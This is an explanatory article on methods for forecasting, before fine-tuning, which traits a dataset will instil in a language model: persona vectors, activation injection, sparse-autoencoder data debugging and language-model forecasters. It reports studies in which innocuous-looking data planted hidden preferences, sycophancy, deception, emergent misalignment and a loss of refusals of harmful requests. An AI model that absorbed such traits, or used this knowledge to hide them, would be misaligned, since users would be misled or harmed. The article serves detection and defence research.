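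Suppose a teacher writes the number 7 half of the time without the owl prompt and 60% of the time with it. As evidence for the prompt, each 7 then scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and each other number scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. With the prompt, the average score is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.02, so a single number is very weak evidence. Over 10,000 numbers, however, the total is about 200, with a standard deviation of only about 20. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves, for a similar score, that the average is never negative when the data come from the biased teacher.

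The same calculation suggests why the request mattered so much in the insecure-code experiment. Suppose a helpful model would answer an ordinary request with flawed code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Flawed code then favours malice by log(0.50/0.01) = 3.9. If a teacher asks for flawed code, the two probabilities might be 90% and 95%, and the same answer favours malice by only 0.05. These probabilities are invented, but they show how identical answers could change a model by very different amounts.

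According to the theory, ordinary data can have hidden effects too. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on subsets of a public preference dataset. The examples in each subset slightly favoured a chosen behaviour. One subset made models reply in Spanish, although it contained no Spanish. Others made them mention a particular animal or act like a power-hungry ruler. The effects also appeared in models from other families. Nathan Hu and colleagues found subsets of the same dataset that encouraged flattery.

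The team could use the theory to forecast flattery by writing a system prompt that describes it, measuring how much the prompt changes the probability of each training answer, and adding up the results. This requires the target model but no training. However, the sum gives only the likely direction of the change, not how often the tuned model will flatter. In Nief and colleagues' work, student models mentioned wolves in 9.1% of answers at LoRA rank 4 and 50.4% at rank 32, although the sum for their training data would be the same at both ranks.

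## Do a model's activations show what a dataset will teach it?

A forecaster can look at the target model's activations while it processes the training data, instead of comparing the probabilities of answers. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. For example, the further the activations lie along the direction for flattery, the more flattering the text tends to be. The hospital team could run its ten datasets through the model and see which concepts they activate, without changing any parameters.

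### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how Runjin Chen and colleagues automatically find the direction for a character trait. They only have to describe the trait in ordinary language. A program then writes opposing instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid with the user", and the target model answers the same questions under both.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100, both for how well it follows the instruction and for coherence, and the program discards answers that score too low on either. It then averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens in the remaining answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

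v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for answers that show its opposite. Both sets answer the same questions in the same language, so the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the trait. The result, v, is the persona vector.

A direction could accompany a trait without influencing it. To rule this out, researchers add the vector to the model's activations while it writes, a technique called steering. Anthropic did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three main traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). The steered models began to talk about unethical acts, flatter the user or invent information, depending on the vector. The research also covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

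A forecast also requires the direction to keep representing the same trait as training changes the model. The evidence for this is encouraging. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. For some traits, vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pre-training still steered the finished chat model, which had gone through the rest of pre-training and three further stages of training. A single fine-tuning run is a much smaller change. But the vector for humour still had little effect on the model at the end of pre-training, so a team should test that its vector steers the model before relying on it for a forecast.

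### The projection difference

The projection of a text onto a persona vector measures how far its activations lie in that direction. To forecast the effect of a dataset, Anthropic's method compares the projection of the dataset's answers with that of the answers the model would have given itself:

ΔP = (1/n) Σ_i v̂ · [ a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, y′_i) ]

The dataset has n questions x_i with answers y_i, and y′_i is the target model's own answer to the same question. The term a(x, y) is the average activation over the answer y, and v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. The dot is again a sum of entry-by-entry products.

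Suppose a model has only two activations. Its flattering answers average (5, 4) and its candid answers average (2, 0), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The hospital team compares two datasets:

| Dataset | Activations on the dataset's answers | Projection | Activations on the model's own answers | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
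| Reassuring anxious patients | (6, 4) | 6.8 | (6, 3.5) | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The forecast is that the drug-interaction dataset will increase flattery more, because its answers are more flattering than the model's own answers to the same questions. The answers that reassure patients are more flattering than the drug-interaction answers, but the model already answers such questions in almost the same way, so training on them should change little.

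Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) connect this comparison to influence functions in *Concept Influence*. They start from a training example's influence on a concept's activation, v · a, instead of on the loss for a test question. Computing this exactly would require the inverse Hessian, so they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in all directions. They then assume that a change in the activations on a training example carries over unchanged to the test question. This leaves the direction in which the example pulls the activations, which they approximate by the difference between the dataset's answer and the model's own.

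All of these steps are rough. The assumption about the test question is especially strong, because it removes any dependence on how similar that question is to the training data. This may explain a weakness that Kowal and colleagues found. They mixed good examples in equal parts with bad medical advice, objectionable opinions, insecure code or wrong math solutions. They then ranked the examples by each method and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. For the trait of evil, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, which resemble the test questions. It was less reliable on math, where the bad examples look nothing like the test questions.

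The projection difference took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, which also need a separate calculation of the Hessian. Leaving out the model's own answers cut the time to 57 seconds, but this version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful math examples. On a real collection of conversations, the faster version gave the best results of any method. Training on the safest 5% of the data matched the full dataset's conversation score of 67 and lowered the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8. Comparing the data with the model's own answers is therefore sound in principle, but it is not always worth the extra time.

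### Forecasts for whole datasets

Anthropic tested the projection difference on datasets built to produce unwanted traits. Some of the datasets showed no obvious sign of the trait they caused. For example, training on mistaken answers to math questions made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Datasets with a larger projection difference generally produced models that showed more of the trait. Anthropic also reports a strong correlation between how strongly a model showed the trait and how far fine-tuning had moved its activations along the vector. That movement can be measured only after the run, so it can't be used to forecast the result.

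Anthropic tested less artificial data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. It trained one model on the samples with the highest projection differences, one on those with the lowest, and one on a random selection. The high group increased the trait compared with the random group, and the low group usually reduced it. This remained true after a language model had removed samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples would be hard for a reader to flag. Requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, perhaps because the model learned to guess what the user had left out.

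These tests are easier than the hospital team's task would be. The datasets built for the tests range from correct answers to blatant misbehaviour, and the LMSYS groups come from the two extremes of a very large collection. Ten clinical datasets would probably differ much less. The results support using the projection difference to find the worst dataset in a varied set, but they provide little evidence about whether it can rank several decent ones.

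### Training a model against what it believes

In *Knowingly Wrong*, an independent team (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which persona vectors detect a problem but don't accurately measure how serious it is. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, using five datasets of increasing wrongness for each subject. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most absurd.

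Before any training, they also projected the 20 datasets onto eight persona vectors from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Within a subject, the projection onto dishonesty usually rose with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, the dishonesty projection had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured misalignment, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Machiavellianism would have given a useful forecast, but a team choosing a vector beforehand would have had at least as much reason to pick dishonesty, because the data was full of false statements.

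Part of this failure comes from leaving out the model's own answers. The four subjects started from different levels, so even very wrong answers about sports had a negative projection onto dishonesty. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers to the same questions might have removed these differences, as it did for the two hospital datasets.

Another experiment used a better comparison and still found a failure. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts that the model knew, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and created two datasets that contradicted each one. In one, the instructions told the model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. In the other, the instructions described a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on ordinary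 questions and answers.

For all 12 facts, the dataset made by telling the model to lie caused more misalignment on the standard questions than the other false dataset. For seven of the facts, the researchers projected both false datasets onto the persona vectors and subtracted the projection of a matching true dataset. Both false datasets projected further towards hallucination, dishonesty and manipulation than the true one, but by about the same amount. A forecaster using these projections would therefore have predicted about equal harm from the two.

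The difference seems to depend on whether the model comes to believe what it learns to say. After training on the lies, misalignment was highest in the models whose activations still represented the true fact as true, with a correlation of 0.96. That measurement requires the tuned model, but a related one can be made before training. In each of the four subjects, the original model's preference for the true answer over the false one had a correlation above 0.8 with later misalignment. A correlation that high is not very surprising with only five levels of wrongness per subject. The original model's preference also could not have distinguished the two false datasets, because its initial belief in the fact is the same for both.

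### Data2Behavior

A persona vector covers only the trait that someone chose to extract. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues avoid this step by using the average activation of the dataset itself. They call the task Data2Behavior. The method averages the activations h_i at the last token of each training example:

h̄ = (1/n) Σ_i h_i

It then adds this average to the model's activations a while the model answers test questions:

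ã = a + α h̄

The method applies the injection at every layer, and the number α sets its strength. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour.

The main test used datasets with a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. Their texts never mention the panda, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, but training on them can change how often a model names one of these as its favourite. The table shows the rates for Qwen3-14B:

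| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are close. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction, but it suggests an occasional mention, and the fine-tuned model names Reagan almost every time. The forecast for New York is in the wrong direction. Across all four, the forecasts have an RMSE of 55 points, against 58 for always predicting no change. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of the datasets, so the method does detect something they miss.

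A comparison with ordinary data partly explains the New York result. When the model was trained on data without the hidden preference, the rate at which it named the city also fell, to 0.8%, slightly lower than with the biased dataset. The injection may have reflected this small push towards New York, but not the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself. The team's model would still have behaved very differently from the forecast.

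### How the injection strength affects the forecast

Choosing α is a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" meant closest to the real outcome, this would not be a forecast, because a team has no outcome to compare with before training. Their appendix instead describes using the highest strength at which the model still writes coherently and looking for the strongest expression of the behaviour.

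Their safety results fit this second description. They trained Qwen3-14B on 100 harmless instructions unrelated to safety, and its rate of unsafe answers to hostile prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. Injection gave a rate of 46.9% at strength 1 and 52.1% at strength 2. At strength 3, the output broke down and the rate dropped to 1.1%. The published forecast is 52.1%, although 46.9% would have been closer.

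So the rule probably did not use the real outcomes, but it still weakens the claim that the method predicts the effects of training. The size of the forecast depends on how much injection the model can tolerate, and there is no clear reason why this should match how much training will change the model. The rule also makes a decrease nearly impossible to predict. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can hardly be lower than the starting rate, and the method could not have forecast the fall in New York.

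This also makes it less impressive that the method predicted the directions correctly. All four safety datasets, two with instructions and two with code, raised the rate of unsafe answers, and the method predicted a rise for each. Its RMSE was 4.7 points, the same as if it had always predicted no change.

Another choice made the method seem better at telling biased data from ordinary data. Wang and colleagues counted forecast changes below a threshold as failed predictions, recorded them as 0%, and treated small changes after real training as no change. The threshold differed between models and tasks. A fairer test would choose the threshold and the strength using some datasets, then apply them unchanged to others.

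The activations seem to contain the hidden signal. When Wang and colleagues converted them into probabilities for words, "New York City" was more likely after the biased texts than after ordinary ones, and the gap grew towards the end of each text. Very few examples were enough to pick up such a signal. At strength 1, the forecast for Reagan was 15.6% with four examples and 16.6% with 256. Using so few examples saves computation, but the similar forecasts also show why the method has difficulty predicting the size of an effect. An average does not show how many examples went into it, but training on four texts would not have the same effect as training on all 8,747.

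### Sparse autoencoders

A team may not know which trait or test question to choose. *Predictive data debugging*, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get a long list of concepts that the model already represents, then looks for those that the training data rewards.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many concepts. An SAE is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large set:

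a ≈ b + Σ_g f_g d_g

Each g is a feature with its own direction d_g, and f_g is how active it is on the current token. The constant b is the same for all tokens. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close to a as possible while keeping almost all the f_g at zero. This limit encourages each feature to represent something specific, such as legal language or an apology. To find out what a feature represents, people or language models look at the texts that activate it most. Researchers therefore name an SAE's features after finding their directions, whereas for a persona vector they choose the trait first and then find its direction.

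*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which around 128 are active on a typical token. The SAE captures 83% of the variance in the activations on the paper's training data, so the forecast would miss any concept that lies only in the remaining 17%.

SAEs also tend to split one concept into many narrow features. For instance, bold text in a web page and bold text in a scientific document might have separate features. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gives 814 groups.

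### From features to forecasts

Predictive data debugging works on data for preference training with DPO. Concepts that appear more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones should become more common after training. For each pair of answers and each group of features R, Bhalla and colleagues calculate

u = (1/|R|) Σ_{g∈R} ( 1[c_g > τ] − 1[r_g > τ] )

Here c_g is the share of tokens in the preferred answer on which feature g is active, and r_g is the corresponding share for the rejected answer. The threshold τ is 1%, and |R| is the number of features in the group.

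Suppose a group of four features represents refusals. In one pair, the preferred answer complies with a request to describe a crime, and none of the four features passes the threshold. The rejected answer refuses, and three of the four features pass the threshold. Then u = (0 − 3)/4 = −0.75, so this pair rewards the model for not refusing.

The next step is to find out where in the dataset this happens. The method sorts the pairs into 512 clusters according to which concepts appear in either answer. It deliberately ignores which answer was preferred. If it had used that information, the clusters would differ in their preferences by construction, and finding a difference would prove nothing. The score for a cluster B is then

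Δ = (average of u inside B) − (average of u outside B)

If u for refusals averages −0.50 in a cluster of crime stories and −0.10 elsewhere, Δ is −0.40. The method therefore predicts that DPO will discourage refusals more in such stories than in other conversations. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes general tendencies, such as preferred answers being longer and so activating more features of every kind. The method also splits the data in half and keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in both halves.

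A second version of the method starts by grouping the features that are active in the prompts. It then selects the prompts that express each group most strongly and compares the two answers to each one. This gives more specific forecasts, such as that the model will praise users when they ask speculative questions about physics.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. Forecasts for the whole dataset had an R² of 0.9 with these changes, and forecasts for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. A typical group of prompts made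 up about 0.1% of the data, which may have been too little to change the model noticeably.

The paper describes these figures as correlations, so they probably measure how well a straight line fits the points. If so, the Pearson's r values would be about 0.95 and 0.76. Forecasts can correlate this strongly with the results without getting the size of any change right.

The test also favoured the forecast by using one model, one dataset and prompts from that dataset, and by measuring changes in the same features that had produced the forecast. DPO trains the model to make preferred answers more likely on these prompts, so its answers should move towards the preferred ones if training works at all. It would be useful to know how well simple word counts from the preferred and rejected answers could predict the same changes. The high R² shows that features can summarise what preference data rewards,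 but it doesn't show how the model will behave on prompts from other sources.

The forecast about safety is stronger evidence because its test was independent of the SAE. The features showed that many pairs in Dolci reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a pair whose prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred answer complies, and the rejected one refuses. As forecast, the model refused harmful requests less often on standard safety tests after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues found the same drop in two Olmo models and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset.

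The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so part of the change was a general shift towards compliance. If the hospital team's model stopped refusing to discuss overdoses, it might be more useful to nurses but also more dangerous to a patient in crisis.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

This method is attractive mainly because it can reveal changes for which no test exists. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of prompts asking for help with sensitive topics, where DPO taught the model to add more web links. Almost all of the links were invented. Another cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals, and after DPO the model readily wrote such stories.

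The physics example is closer to the hospital team's worries. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed after DPO, but when users asked profound-sounding or nonsensical questions about physics, the trained model praised them, where the earlier version had answered neutrally. A medical dataset could similarly make a model more sycophantic for one type of patient or complaint without changing its overall sycophancy score.

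Goodfire also tested the method on a problem with a known cause. The researchers altered about 5% of the training data so that preferred answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. The method identified the change from the data, though this was an easy case because all the altered answers contained a distinctive word.

If the forecasts identify real causes, acting on them should change the result. To improve safety, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the training signal, which restored refusals of harmful requests and kept much of the improvement in general ability. They had less success with behaviours tied to particular prompts. Their best attempts reduced all four they tried, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan fiction did not fully prevent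 the model from writing more of it, and they later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data for the earlier, supervised stage. A forecast based on one dataset can therefore miss what the model learned from an earlier one.

Ai2 (2026) describes how its Olmo models made this tracing possible. Ai2 publishes the training data, recipes and checkpoints from each stage, so Goodfire's researchers could take the version of Olmo from before preference training, change the preference data and measure the effect of that change alone. They traced part of the loss of safety to individual preference pairs. Ai2 reports no separate accuracy figure for forecasts on Olmo, so the R² of 0.9 applies only to the Llama model.

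### What the team must know beforehand

The three methods leave different things for people to decide before training:

| Method | What the team must supply | Data it needs | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | A description of the trait | Prompts with answers | Which datasets will increase the trait more |
| Data2Behavior | Test questions and a way to score the answers | Any texts | How often the behaviour will occur |
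| Predictive data debugging | Neither a trait nor a test question | Preferred and rejected answers | Which concepts will become more or less common, and where |

If the hospital team is worried about flattery, the projection difference is the most direct choice. It would miss invented links unless someone had thought to extract a vector for them. Data2Behavior depends slightly less on anticipating the behaviour, because a broad question can bring out an unexpected answer. But the questions still have to touch on the behaviour, so asking for a favourite animal will not reveal a preference for a president.

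Predictive data debugging requires neither, but it takes more work afterwards. With 814 groups of features and 512 clusters, it has more than 400,000 combinations to rank. A language model describes the groups and clusters, but someone has to read the highest-ranked combinations and decide which changes are undesirable. The team's clinical datasets also contain only one answer per question, so they have no rejected answers. In principle, the model's own answers could be used instead, as they are in the projection difference, but the reported R² values might not hold for that version.

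The methods also differ in how well they detect a problem that affects only part of a dataset. If 0.1% of the examples have a projection difference of 5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.005, which is easy to overlook. Data2Behavior also averages over the whole dataset. Predictive data debugging can find a small group of problem examples because it analyzes each cluster separately. A team using persona vectors can reduce the risk of missing one by examining the highest-scoring examples as well as the average. In Kowal and colleagues' mixture with insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times higher.

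None of the three methods accounts for the training settings, which can determine the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on insecure code. Training with LoRA moved the model's activations towards a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The projection difference would be the same for both runs. To forecast a particular run from it, the team would need results from earlier runs with similar settings, which would show how much a model usually changes at a given difference.

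## Can a language model read a dataset and forecast the result?

If the hospital team wants to fine-tune a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the team can't see the activations, but it can still show the dataset to another language model and ask what training on it would do. Chen and colleagues tested this approach with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. For each question, the forecasting model estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given target model on a given dataset will make one failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, more common.

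### How the benchmark decides the answer

Ten of the datasets each contain one kind of misbehaviour in one field. In the medical dataset, for example, the assistant invents statistics and cites a review that doesn't exist. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the intended misbehaviour but would probably pass a safety review. Six datasets contain correct answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 come from two real training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. Ten of these 16 include bad examples, which make up 10% to 50% of the data.

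The outcome is a yes only if the rise in misaligned answers is both statistically significant and larger than harmless training produces. The second condition is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be significant. The average rise must therefore exceed a floor:

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ is the average rise when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets, and σ is the standard deviation of those rises. Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless runs would exceed the floor.

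Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The floor is then 1.3 points. A clinical dataset that raises sycophancy from 3% to 4% would count as a no, and one that raises it to 5% could count as a yes. Some models hardly change after harmless training, so their floor is close to zero and a very small rise can count as a yes. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of yes outcomes were rises of less than one point.

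For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every test question pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset, neither of which was in the forecaster's training data. They wanted to imitate a developer who has results only from weaker models and needs to know how a stronger one will respond to new data. TuneAhead's random split did not test this. But the 426 test questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, so the test covers less variety than the number of questions suggests.

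### Asking for a forecast directly

In the simplest method, a language model receives the definition of the failure mode, ten sample test questions, 100 training examples and the rule for what counts as a yes. It also receives a description of the target model, including how often that model misbehaved before training. It then estimates the probability of a yes.

The 17 leading models that Chen and colleagues tested this way had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.653, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Two of the forecasters did no better when shown 200 or 350 training examples instead of 100.

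A model might have information about how training will change it that other models lack, so Chen and colleagues also asked the target models to forecast their own behaviour. Their forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, worse than guessing. This is only weak evidence that the models lack such information, because they were less capable than the other forecasters and may be worse at this kind of forecasting in general.

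Results from other models helped much more. Three leading models improved from AUROCs of 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when their prompts included the outcomes of weaker models trained on the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first outcome included. A team would have to fine-tune at least one other model on every candidate dataset to get this information, as it would with a proxy model.

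### Four inputs and a regression

Chen and colleagues got their best forecasts by measuring four things separately and combining them with a formula:

| Input | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, α | How often the failure mode emerged in past runs | Failure mode |
| Specific push, γ | How coherently the data pushes towards this failure mode | Dataset and failure mode |
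| Strongest push, B | The highest value of γ across all failure modes | Dataset |
| Prior tendency, b | How often the target model picks the misaligned answers before training | Model and failure mode |

Two language models produce γ. The first, GPT-5, acts as an auditor. It can search the dataset, count words and draw random samples, and it typically reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples. It also checks for triggers, such as a rare word that makes the assistant misbehave. It then writes a report of at most 200 words on any bad patterns and how common they are. It isn't told which failure mode the question concerns. For a dataset of business advice, it reported that nearly all the answers agreed with the user's premise, even when different users held opposite views.

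Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads this report, some of the examples and the definition of the failure mode. It rates from 0 to 100 how coherent and deliberate the push towards that behaviour is, and γ is the average of five ratings. B is included because emergent misalignment often spreads well beyond the behaviour in the data. Across datasets, B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

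A logistic regression, fitted to past runs, turns the inputs into a probability p:

log( p/(1 − p) ) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four inputs are average, p is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation below average, p falls to 2%. If both are one standard deviation above, p rises to 48%, or to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average.

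The weight on γ is negative because the formula includes two nearly identical inputs, γ and B, which have a correlation of 0.97. It is not evidence that pushing a model towards flattery makes flattery less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed γ and refitted the formula, the forecasts were just as good.

On the held-out models and datasets, this forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. It was right 69.7% of the time when yes and no were equally common. Across 200 other random splits of the models and datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so a team may get a different value on its own data.

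Most of the forecaster's ability to rank cases comes from the inputs. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt, without the regression, its AUROC was 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the 0.17 from always predicting 22%. The regression had learned from past runs what probability to assign to each combination of inputs. More flexible formulas, such as boosted trees, did slightly worse on the held-out models, probably because they overfit the weaker models used for training.

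### Differences between datasets and between models

The base rate alone, which reflects only that some failure modes are more likely to emerge than others, has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the models that were only prompted. But the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help the hospital team choose among its ten. Adding the target model's prior tendency raises the AUROC to 0.736 without using the data, and reading the data raises it to about 0.80.

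Chen and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately within each failure mode. It was 0.70 without reading the data and 0.79 with all four inputs. Because the base rate is constant within a failure mode, the 0.70 must come from differences in prior tendency between models. The hospital team has only one target model, so these differences would not help it either. The most relevant figure for the team would be the AUROC for ranking datasets with the model and failure mode both fixed, which could be higher or lower than 0.79.

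For one model and one failure mode, only γ and B differ between datasets. Because the two are so similar, the forecaster would rank the team's ten datasets in nearly the same order for flattery as for deception. It could identify the most dangerous dataset, but its prediction of what that dataset would teach would come mostly from the base rates. The choice of model also affects its forecasts only weakly, because it enters through b, which has the smallest weight. Chen and colleagues say the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

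The held-out datasets also suit a forecaster that works by reading the data. For example, a careful reader could see what was wrong with the flattering business advice. But the auditor would find nothing to report in a file of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls, even though training on that file could still change the student model. Every run also used about 1,000 examples and a standard recipe for its model, so the forecaster doesn't take the learning rate or the number of epochs as input.

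### Removing examples before training

If a forecast identifies a risk, a team could try to remove the examples that cause it. In the method that Chen and colleagues tested, the forecaster estimates the risk of each failure mode. If any risk is higher than it would be for harmless data, a language model prompted with the forecast and its reasoning removes examples of that behaviour from the dataset. The process repeats until no failure mode has a raised risk.

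The first test used a mixture with known problems. Half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, a quarter contained flattering business advice, and a quarter contained coding help in which the assistant deliberately did poor work. The language model found 2% of the poor coding examples without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of this improvement came from the wording of the instructions, since the model found 9% when given more neutral instructions and no forecast.

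They then filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, which had already passed OpenAI's safety filter, and fine-tuned several models on what remained. The forecast-based method removed 244 conversations. The table gives the average increase in misaligned answers over 15 failure modes, in percentage points, with any decreases counted as zero:

| Target model | All 1,000 conversations | 244 removed using forecasts | 244 removed at random |
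|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misalignment on all three models, but random removal worked better on GPT-4.1. The improvements are small, and chance in training may explain some of them. Random removal should not make the remaining data more harmful on average, yet it doubled the increase in misalignment on Qwen3.5-4B. If chance can add two points, it could also explain the 1.1-point reduction from filtering. The published error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so they cannot rule this out.

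The benefit was even less clear in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. One model talks to the target for up to 30 turns, and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The 0.04 difference between the two tuned versions is too small to distinguish from zero. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version showed no advantage.

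Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two tests. The forecaster learned to judge whole datasets, but filtering requires judging single examples. It also learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. Short conversations may rarely put enough pressure on a model to reveal what it has learned, and UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for filtering to matter. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with flattering business advice, filtering lowered the multiple-choice measure by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron-3 Super. They did not repeat the open-ended audit on that mixture.

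### Training a forecaster on past outcomes

A language model can also learn to forecast from examples of past outcomes. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, on questions and correct answers from their benchmark. Its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.682. The fine-tuned model beat every untrained model that received the same prompt, but it did not beat the regression or the untrained models that also saw the outcomes of weaker models.

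This kind of training had worked better on a related problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of tests. For example, the ideas could be two methods for making a model ignore its safety training. They collected the ideas and results from conference papers and used 6,000 older pairs for training. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training data cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

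Their system also searched earlier papers for relevant evidence. With this help, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time. The 51.9% may still reflect some skill, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the idea listed first would score 0%.

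A forecaster could also exploit superficial clues, such as a preference for newer or more complicated methods. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system much. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. They also tested it on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new research. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat the leading general models at such comparisons.

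In both projects, training on written reasoning worked worse than training on the answers alone. Wen and colleagues' system scored only 48% when it learned from its own explanations, even though they had discarded those that led to wrong answers. Inkling's AUROC was 0.542 with this method. An explanation can reach the right answer by luck, so a model that starts near chance may be learning from poor reasoning. The selection also skewed Inkling's training data toward "no" outcomes. Inkling rarely predicted a "yes", so it produced an acceptable explanation for 87% of the "no" outcomes but only 34% of the "yes" outcomes.

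### Language models compared with researchers

People also find these forecasts difficult. Wen and colleagues gave experts 45 of their pairs on language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), well below the system's 29 (64.4%). The best experts on each topic, chosen after the results were known, were right on 27, only two fewer than the system.

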